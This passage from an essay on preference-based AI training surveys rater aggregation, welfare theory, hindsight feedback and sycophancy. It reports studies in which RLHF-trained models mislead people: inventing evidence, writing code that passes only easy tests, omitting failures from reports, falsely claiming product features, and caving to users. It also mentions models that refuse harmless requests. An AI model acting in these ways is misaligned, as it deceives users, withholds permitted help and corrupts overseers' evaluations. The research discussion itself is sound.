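Even this average can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, but it can be if the developer knows each rater's type. Suppose panels of three people from the majority and two from the minority judge x and y, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. At s = 5, all five pick y about 5% of the time and all five pick x about once in 90,000 panels. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 8.5. Dividing by the five panel members and by s gives 0.34, exactly the gap between the average utilities of y (0.70) and x (0.36). This works because the probability of a unanimous verdict is the product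 of the members' individual probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the sum of their individual reward differences.

At s = 50, the method still favours y, but only about one panel in 3.3 million would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any such method that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage.

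The researchers tested the unanimous method by simulating three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Standard DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, and the modified version did so for 71.7%. For separate reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. The gains are modest. The researchers also kept simulating new choices for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

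Even a second comparison from each person helps because, as with the café record, it can distinguish firm camps from people with no preference. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of types. A developer could then favour answers acceptable to everyone over divisive answers with the same average score.

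Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement without knowing who the raters are. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then measured how often models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model did so 4% of the time when trained on the harmlessness half, 52% when trained on the helpfulness half, and 25% when trained on both. Using the low end of the score range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model trained on both halves. The conflict in this dataset came from the raters' instructions, so a developer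 could also have removed it by recording which instruction applied to each pair.

### Whose choices enter the data

All these methods average over raters, who may differ from users. In the case with x and y at s = 5, the better answer, y, wins if raters resemble users. But if the minority makes up 40% of users and supplies 15% of the comparisons, x wins 53–47. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. That slightly improves the answers for most customers but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

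Published figures on commercial raters are scarce. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of AI developers' documents, summarises what Anthropic reported about the raters for its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data. All were based in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. Anthropic selected many of them for being the most prolific. For Claude 3, the passage the survey quotes describes the workers' tasks and the platforms that hire them, but not who the workers are.

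*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares eight collections of human judgements, not all of them preferences between chatbot answers. PRISM had 1,303 raters, of whom 50% were men and 68.5% were White. Across the six collections with figures on ethnicity, the White share ranges from 20% to 68.5%. The number of judgements per rater varies even more. PRISM has about six, while another collection has about 430, with 51,340 judgements from 119 raters. Reward model training normally gives each judgement equal weight, regardless of who made it, so a few prolific raters can outweigh many occasional ones.

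Developers can correct some imbalances by choosing whom to include. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. In Brazil, men made up 55.5% of all raters and 52.5% of those in the balanced subset. The researchers also recorded education and political orientation but didn't balance the subsets on them. Balancing helps only if the people who disagree about answers also differ in the traits the developer balances. It wouldn't change the result in the case with x and y at s = 50, where the raters already match the users exactly and the worse answer still wins.

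Raters may also have reason to misreport their preferences, because the Borda count rewards tactical voting. A rater who wants B to win can help it by picking a weak third answer over B's strongest rival when asked to compare those two. Paid workers have little motive to do this, but an organised group of users with a feedback button might.

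## Whether satisfying preferences is the same as improving welfare

In the results on distortion, the goal is to maximise average utility. When utility measures how strongly people prefer an answer, a policy that achieves this goal also maximises their welfare only if satisfying people's preferences is the same as improving their welfare. Philosophers and economists have disagreed about this since the nineteenth century.

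### Three kinds of theory

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theories, which economists usually put in terms of preferences, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that others, such as being deceived, are bad for them.

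On all three kinds of theory, losing one's savings is normally bad, because it causes distress, frustrates most of a person's other plans, and takes away security. But the theories can disagree about the chatbot's reply. Suppose the café does well, and the user never learns that the chatbot would have praised any plan. A hedonist would say that answer B was good for this user, who enjoyed the praise and came to no harm. On a desire theory, it depends on whether the user wanted an honest opinion. If so, B left that desire unfulfilled, even though the user will never know. An objective list theorist could say that being misled was bad for the user in itself. This user would rate B highly however long the developer waited before asking for a rating.

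The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you believed they were real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism on this basis alone. People may get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so a hedonist can explain this intuition without accepting it.

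Desire theories have difficulties too. Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure and is supplied free for life. The addict wakes each morning with a very strong desire for the drug and satisfies that desire at once. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction improves the addict's life, which is hard to believe. Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer not to become addicted, so on this view addiction would make their lives worse, however many morning desires the drug satisfied.

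Preference data for chatbots record local preferences, meaning a rater's choices between two replies to the same prompt. Raters never choose between a year of conversations with a chatbot that praises every business plan and a year with one that asks about the finances.

### Correcting preferences for error

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential defence of the preference view in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He starts from a principle he calls *preference autonomy*, which holds that in deciding what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". But he thinks it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. So he separates a person's *manifest preferences*, which show in their behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion,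 from their *true preferences*. These are the preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi identifies a person's good with the satisfaction of their true preferences.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for a medicine that won't work on his infection, because he wrongly thinks it is the best one. His informed preference is for the medicine that works. Harsanyi also sets aside preferences that aren't really the person's own, such as a compulsion to keep washing one's hands, or a fashionable taste that someone has faked for so long that they believe it is real.

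The café user may be in the same position as the man with pneumonia, with a manifest preference for B and a true preference for A. A user who knew everything about the café would have no reason to ask, so the relevant preference is the one this better-informed user would have about what the actual user hears now.

Harsanyi accepts that nobody can observe informed preferences directly and calls them theoretical constructs, so somebody has to estimate them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who "purify" people's choices of error, as if each person had a rational agent with consistent preferences hidden inside. If a rater had no view and clicked anyway, removing the errors may not reveal any preference.

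A deeper objection is that even a fully informed person can prefer something that seems worthless. John Rawls imagined a person whose greatest wish is to count blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do important work in mathematics and still prefers the grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for him, while others take the case to show that welfare isn't the satisfaction of informed preferences. Parfit argues that it doesn't matter whether such people exist, because anyone who admits that the imagined man is making his life worse has already given up the theory. That seems right as philosophy, but it matters less to a developer, because a target that differed from welfare only in cases like this one could still work very well in practice.

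Concern for other people is a more practical problem. Harsanyi argues against hedonism that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. This shows that people want things besides their own happiness, but not that getting those things always makes their lives better. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a hedonist reply, adds that measuring welfare by informed preferences counts such concern more than once. If the café user wants to invest partly to help the friend, the friend's gain counts once as the friend's welfare and again as the satisfaction of the user's preference.

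Harsanyi himself excludes sadistic, envious and malicious preferences, even well-informed ones, when he adds up the good of a whole society. Preferences are then no longer the only standard, because someone has to decide which of them are antisocial.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give up the claim that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. People often care about things other than their own good, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, they argue, when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, draws three conditions from Hausman's work:

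1. The person has true beliefs about the available alternatives.
2. The person is competent to judge which alternative is better for them.
3. The person's choice aims at their own welfare.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. In one of Hersch's examples, someone knowingly drinks poisoned water because nothing else will convince the authorities that the supply is contaminated. The first two conditions hold, but the choice isn't evidence that drinking the water was good for that person.

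A hypothetical coding question meets all three conditions fairly well. A user asks for a function that sorts a list of dates and runs the code in both answers. One sorts the dates and the other crashes. The user now knows what each answer does, and can judge which is better for them because they need sorted dates. They also have little reason to choose on any basis other than getting the job done. A paid rater can run the same code, and the request makes the user's purpose plain. The fit isn't perfect, because working code can contain a security flaw that neither the user nor the rater notices, and a student might have learned more from a hint.

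The café example doesn't meet the first condition, because the user doesn't know whether the business is losing money and so doesn't know what is likely to follow from acting on either answer.

Even with the accounts, the user would have to judge how well they would cope without the savings, and whether the friendship would survive a refusal better than a failed investment. Someone excited about a plan may judge this poorly. A paid rater is even less able to judge it, knowing nothing about the user's income, age or friend.

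The third condition is doubtful for the user, who may be willing to lose money for the friend's sake. For a paid rater it fails in every comparison, because the rater isn't the person whose welfare is at stake. Even if we restated the condition to require that the rater aim at the *user's* welfare, a rater who prefers B for its friendly tone, or because it seems to fit a written rule, wouldn't meet it.

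So the 70 clicks for B are weak evidence about the user's welfare, and they don't suggest that A is better, because the café may be a sound investment.

A developer who accepts this account needs a way to tell which prompts resemble the coding question. Hausman relies on platitudes, which are claims about welfare that nearly everyone accepts, such as that illness is bad for people. Hersch reads these as a guide to the kinds of situation in which people choose well for themselves. The high-stakes subjects that OpenAI listed for its InstructGPT raters, such as medical advice, could serve as a rough first way to sort prompts, though OpenAI wrote the list for a different purpose. Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence we have. For chatbots, only comparing ratings with later outcomes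 could show this.

### Gabriel's six targets

*Alignment* means making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) sets out six possible answers to the question of what AI systems should be aligned with. The café examples here are invented.

- **Instructions.** The system does what the user literally asks. "Is this plan good?" gets a yes or a no.
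- **Expressed intentions.** It does what the user meant, which may have been "help me decide".
- **Revealed preferences.** It does what the user's behaviour shows they prefer. A user who has always rewarded encouragement gets B.
- **Informed preferences.** It does what the user would want if they were rational and had seen the accounts.
- **Interests.** It does what is objectively best for the user.
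- **Values.** It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. The friend's interests now count too.

Gabriel has three main objections to revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt their wants to what they think they can get. Sen and Williams similarly suggest in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. Freedom would still be good for that person. A chatbot user who has learned to expect little from a job or a marriage might likewise prefer advice that keeps those expectations low.

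Targeting informed preferences removes many mistakes, but a person with all the facts can still want to harm themselves or others. Gabriel finds interests a more promising target because people disagree less about the main elements of a good life, such as health, security, education and relationships, than about what it is rational to want. But a theft can be in the thief's interest, so Gabriel concludes that an AI system needs moral principles that can combine and limit the other targets. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them? (2024)* criticises his definition of values as too vague to put into practice.

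*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and observes that developers in practice rely heavily on preferences, despite an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough. It is generous even to call paid raters' choices revealed preferences in this sense. Gabriel mostly considers one person and one AI system, so the revealed preferences on the list are the user's own. A paid rater is a stranger choosing on the user's behalf, and the reward model averages that rater's choices with those of other strangers.

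### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target, partly because people's values don't always reduce to a single ranking. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good, since a slightly higher salary in one country wouldn't settle the choice. A reward model, however, has to score one option higher or score both the same. The café user's choice between savings and friendship may be similar, and if so, a good adviser would explain what is at stake without pretending to know the answer.

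They also argue that preferences change. If someone changes their mind because they learned something, a developer can aim at the better-informed preference. But preferences also drift and adapt to people's surroundings, including addictive or oppressive ones. In those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, and more information won't show which one the system should serve. The system itself may have caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their choices is indistinguishable from one that gets its results by shaping what they want.

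A further argument, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that a rater who says which answer is more helpful or truthful is judging how well each answer meets a standard, rather than expressing a preference about their own life. The ratings are therefore information about that standard. On this view, RLHF already trains models to meet standards for a role, although developers describe it as training on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to do this openly. They argue that a general-purpose chatbot should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, which admits what it doesn't know about the user, leaves hard choices to the user, and respects other people's interests. They also argue that everyone affected should have a say in what the standard is.

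This fits OpenAI's detailed rules for InstructGPT better than some other data. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2022 paper on Anthropic's early training, in which the researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so each worker applied their own standard. Users who vote on replies to their own questions get no standard, and their votes do look like preferences.

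Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward model's single score can be adequate for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people usually know how to trade off cost against quality or detail against brevity. Hausman's conditions divide the cases in much the same way, but for a different reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections are strongest for questions like the café one, but their ideal of a good assistant doesn't fully answer that question either. Whoever writes the standard has to decide when an assistant should bring up the accounts with a user who hoped for encouragement, and it is hard to see how they could decide that without some view of what is good for users.

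### The case for preferences

The strongest defence of preferences is that people have authority over their own lives. A developer that trained a chatbot on its own idea of the good could end up overruling hundreds of millions of adults about their own affairs. This has already happened on a small scale. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues discuss models so cautious that they evaded harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a program). Harsanyi's essay also gives free choice a value of its own. If one option would produce social utility W\* and another a lower amount W\*\*, a person may still choose the second as long as W\*\* plus the value of choosing freely is at least W\*. He was arguing against moral rules that regulate every minute of the day, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that manages its users' lives.

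This argument doesn't require a preference theory of welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone can hold that certain things are good for people regardless of what they want, and also that nobody may impose those things on them. Autonomy can even be on an objective list of such goods. So the argument limits how a chatbot may treat its users, but it doesn't show that giving them what they prefer improves their lives.

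A developer also misapplies it by using it to defend raters' choices, because the authority belongs to the user. If 70 of the 100 raters pick B and training makes B almost universal, the raters have overruled any user who wanted to hear about the accounts. Answer A includes a question and the main risk, and leaves the decision to the user. B is easier to justify if the user has said that they've already looked at the accounts, made up their mind and want only encouragement. The justification is then the user's own request, and it would be just as strong if all 100 raters had picked A.

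Defenders of preferences also say that using them avoids the need for an official theory of the good, which is a real advantage for a product with users of every religion and political outlook. The full claim fails. Harsanyi has to decide which errors to correct and which preferences are antisocial, and Hausman concedes that economists can't treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people without "some notion of what is good for people". The weaker claim that a developer needs only platitudes about what is good for people, not a complete theory, holds up better. A developer can know that losing one's savings is usually bad without settling the dispute between hedonists and their critics.

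Finally, every rival measure is a proxy as well. Surveys measure how satisfied people say they are with their lives, and statistics record how long they live or how many can read, but none of these is welfare itself. Hersch accepts this and uses it against Hausman, arguing that the platitudes that justify treating choices as evidence of welfare often justify treating surveys and objective indicators as evidence too, so they give no special reason to rely on choices when the measures disagree. Suppose the café user picks B today, reports being happy with the advice a month later, and has lost the savings within a year. The evidential account doesn't determine how much weight each of these should get, but training on today's choice alone gives the other two none.

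## When ratings rise and outcomes get worse

When people rate advice at the end of a chat, most of its consequences haven't happened yet. They haven't bought the laptop, taken the job or invested in the café. Their rating therefore includes a forecast, which they base partly on the answer they are rating. An answer can earn a higher rating by helping the user more or by making them expect a better result than they will get, and preference training reinforces both.

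### The forecast inside a rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the utility a person expects when the chat ends, given what they then believe about the world. Hindsight value is the utility of what the person goes on to do, given information about the world that the chatbot's answer can't influence. A chatbot can raise foresight value just by changing the person's beliefs, but it has to change what they do to raise hindsight value.

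In a hypothetical case, a laptop has a 40% chance of doing what a buyer needs. It is worth 1 to the buyer if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest answer gives the 40% chance, so the buyer doesn't buy the laptop and gets 0. A reassuring answer convinces the buyer that the chance is 90%, so the buyer expects a utility of 0.8 and buys the laptop, but gets −0.2 on average. With a choice sharpness of s = 5, the reassuring answer wins 98% of comparisons if people choose at the end of the chat, based on the utility they expect, and 40% if they choose after finding out whether the laptop works.

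Unlike overoptimisation, this problem doesn't show up in fresh ratings collected at the end of the chat, because it can occur even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly.

### Raters who can't see or check everything

Researchers first studied a simpler version of the problem, in which raters miss something that has already happened. In 2024 Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed mathematically what an AI system learns from RLHF when raters see only part of what it did. In an invented example, an assistant installs a program, one step fails, and the assistant writes a report. If the rater sees only the report, omitting the failure earns a better rating than admitting it, so training favours omission. Liang and colleagues write that the analysis mainly concerns systems that withhold information to avoid a bad rating, and that it doesn't cover what happens to the user after the interaction.

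Later that year, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who had little time but everything else they needed to check an answer. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A person then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem, and a person had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

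The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with rewards that imitated human judgement. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

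RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three runs, but people approved the trained models' work more often. The last two columns show how often people accepted the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
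| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Careless judging doesn't explain this, because Wen and colleagues paid people more for correct judgments, and people spent at least as long checking the trained models' work as the earlier versions'. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the tests people thought of. One passed only 27% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was easier to read and its errors were easier to find.

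When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the imitation of hurried human judgement caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study has limits. The models are small by current standards, and only ten people judged the programs. With more time, people would have found some of the errors, since the answers were in the passage.

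No amount of time with an answer reveals what will happen next month, though. Liang and colleagues took up that case in 2025.

### Training a shopping assistant on satisfaction

They built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each conversation the customer picks one of three options or none. Every option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's wine list. The chatbot is given all of this information, but the customer has to ask about the features and, in some versions, the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement. The chatbot's information lists each feature of an option as present, absent or unspecified.

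A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers in training, and no people took part. It exchanged messages with two shops' chatbots, chose what to buy, and rated one shop's service as more satisfactory. For each setting, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons to train small chatbots built on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained some with DPO and others with a reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

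They scored the result for the customer separately from the rating. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while the listing for a third, at $1,010, doesn't give a resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. Buying the $1,010 set scores −1 if it lacks 8K. A DPO-trained chatbot told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

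As PPO training progressed, satisfaction rose while true utility fell in all three settings. The table shows the final results for Llama 2 7B in the shopping setting. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1, and "hindsight" refers to the fix described below.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | End of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| DPO | End of the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
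| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their one requirement, and would have done better to buy nothing. Yet they rated the service close to the maximum, although the rating instructions reserved the lowest mark for chatbots that gave misleading or incorrect information. The customers applied the instructions as well as they could without seeing the list of features.

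PPO did more harm than DPO, and the difference was statistically significant. A likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and optimising for higher scores, while DPO learns only from stored pairs. But DPO also ended well below zero, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

### Judging after a simulated outcome

To fix this problem, Liang and colleagues propose *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens, and the customer learns whether the product met the requirement before rating the service. Lying about the resolution now earns a bad rating. This change raised average true utility from −0.71 to 0.18 under PPO, still far below the 1 that a well-advised customer scores whenever a suitable option exists.

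The simulator doesn't need the conversation as input to predict the outcome, so the chatbot's wording can't make the prediction more favourable. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is therefore safe from this kind of distortion. When they used Llama 2 7B itself as a less accurate simulator, PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12. However, training can still favour responses that benefit from the simulator's errors, even though the chatbot can't change those errors. For example, if the simulator overestimated a brand's reliability, training would favour recommending that brand.

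Hindsight ratings also depend on what the customer learns. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot knew of two suitable machines, at $950 and $770, but mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. The purchase scores 0.81 out of 1 for utility, but a customer who knows only about the product they bought can't tell that a better option existed. When Liang and colleagues instead gave customers full information about all the options, satisfaction matched utility more closely.

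Liang and colleagues prove that the longer a rater waits before judging, the closer the judgement comes to one based on the whole outcome. If the rater judges after N steps, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the part not yet seen can account for at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in total utility. Suppose, for illustration, that each week counts 98% as much as the last. Up to 92% of that difference is then still unseen after three weeks, and up to 34% after a year. The outcome of a purchase is often clear within days, but a career change may take years to play out, and a simulator would have to predict all of them.

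When people rate advice in hindsight, luck also affects their ratings. Suppose some advice leads people to take a risk that gains them 0.5 nine times out of ten and loses them 10 the other time, averaging −0.55. At s = 5, people rating in hindsight would still prefer it to advice to do nothing (worth 0) 83% of the time, because most of them were lucky. The outcome acts as hidden context, as the rater's identity does in the results on averaging. The clicks show how many people gained, but not how much the others lost. This issue hardly arises in the shopping tests, since whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on luck.

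Liang and colleagues ran general tests on Llama 3 8B chatbots whose preference training used only shopping conversations. On one set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 44% before preference training, 43% after training on immediate judgements and 50% after training with hindsight. On a test of spotting false answers to questions, the figures were 57%, 50% and 58%. Training on immediate judgements therefore seems to have made the model slightly less truthful outside shopping, though the changes were mostly small.

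### The shopping test with people

The customers, their judgements and the consequences in these experiments have so far all been simulated. To check the simulated judgements, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority chose the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten in about one test out of 20. The majority's choice also doesn't show how much individuals differed.

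The main human study is stronger evidence. Two hundred people in the United States each received a shopping scenario with a requirement. About half consulted a chatbot trained with DPO on immediate judgements, and the others consulted one trained with hindsight. They could ask about the required feature or the price, received answers the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

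| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would see no meaningful difference between these two chatbots. Those ratings clearly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but had no detectable correlation with it for the one trained on immediate judgements.

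Here the training method varied and people were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the study shows that the choice of feedback caused the difference. But participants didn't spend their own money or receive a television. The researchers set the requirement, and a language model produced the comparisons used for training. True utility measures whether a person got what they had said they needed at a good price. This is close to informed preference, but it doesn't measure whether the purchase improved anyone's life. The chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because the customer couldn't look up the resolution anywhere else.

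A developer might try something easier than simulation and ask raters directly which answer will do more good in the long run. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies to Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline. The raters didn't know who had written each reply. They ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most upvoted human reply, and the gap widened when they ranked by likely long-term benefit. In a second study, human replies polished by a language model came first for overall effectiveness, but polished GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit.

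So changing the question can change which reply raters prefer, and it may draw their attention to consequences they would otherwise ignore. But they are still forecasting from only the post and the replies, and a persuasive reply can distort a long-term forecast as easily as a short-term one.

### What happened to people who took the advice

Much of the advice people seek from chatbots is about their own lives, where nobody can look up the right answer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tracked 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for two to three weeks. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers measured well-being before the chat, straight after it and at the follow-up, combining about ten questionnaires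 into one score.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed even the advice that a language model had classed as hard to reverse, consequential or time-consuming. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI system justified it badly.

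People who had discussed a problem felt worse straight after the chat than the hobby group did. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice gained 0.11 points more than those who hadn't, but people who followed advice about their hobbies gained at least as much. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and people tend to give the answers they think a study is looking for.

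Average results can hide harm to a few people. About 6–8% of people in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, and the rates were similar whether they had discussed problems or hobbies. The researchers screened every reply and replaced the 0.09% that were potentially harmful, so the results may not hold for an unscreened chatbot. The results also don't cover people in crisis or daily chatbot users.

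The study shows that a developer can't treat people's willingness to follow advice as a sign that the advice improves their lives. It isn't evidence of a real-life version of the shopping result, though. Everyone talked to the same model, so the researchers can't say whether preference training made its advice better or worse. Everyone also had a chat, so without a comparison group that had none, they can't say whether both kinds of conversation helped. And the advice, unlike the shopping chatbot's, didn't leave people worse off at the follow-up.

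It also shows how hard it would be to replace simulated hindsight with real hindsight. At the follow-up, the researchers asked whether the advice people followed had made them feel better. The answers were about the same for personal problems as for hobbies. A developer who trained on those answers would learn little about which kind of conversation to encourage, and would have to wait weeks for each answer.

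### Preferring one chatbot and learning from another

Users can also rate a more useful conversation lower because it is less pleasant, even when they have no false beliefs about the future. Hall and Hart (2026) tested this with 438 people, each of whom chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, reports that people liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

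If users' votes depend on enjoyment, a developer who trains on them will favour affirmation over challenge. But the result isn't evidence that challenge is better for people. How much people feel they have learned may not match how much they have learned. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), an experiment with 43 people, found that participants felt they had learned more from a chatbot than from a text-based game, but their later quiz scores didn't follow the same pattern. Longer messages show effort, but users may have spent some of that effort defending a view against the chatbot. Hall and Hart would need to know what happened to the relationships to tell which conversation served people better.

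According to Lee, the default model's effects resembled those of the affirming chatbot on all these measures. That fits the idea that training on approval produces agreement, but Hall and Hart didn't vary the training. The default model's tendency to agree might have come from its pretraining text, the written examples it was trained to imitate, or the company's instructions. Separating these causes requires comparing models before and after preference training.

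## Why training on approval produces agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or sound judgement don't support it. Answer B in the café example, which 70 of the 100 raters picked, is sycophantic even if the café is a good business, because nothing the user has said supports the praise.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots' feedback on a poem or an argument was warmer if the user said they liked it and harsher if they said they disliked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user credited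 a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

Developers had used human feedback to train all five chatbots, but the chatbots also shared pretraining and imitation training, so feedback was not necessarily the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the comparisons themselves.

### What raters and reward models prefer

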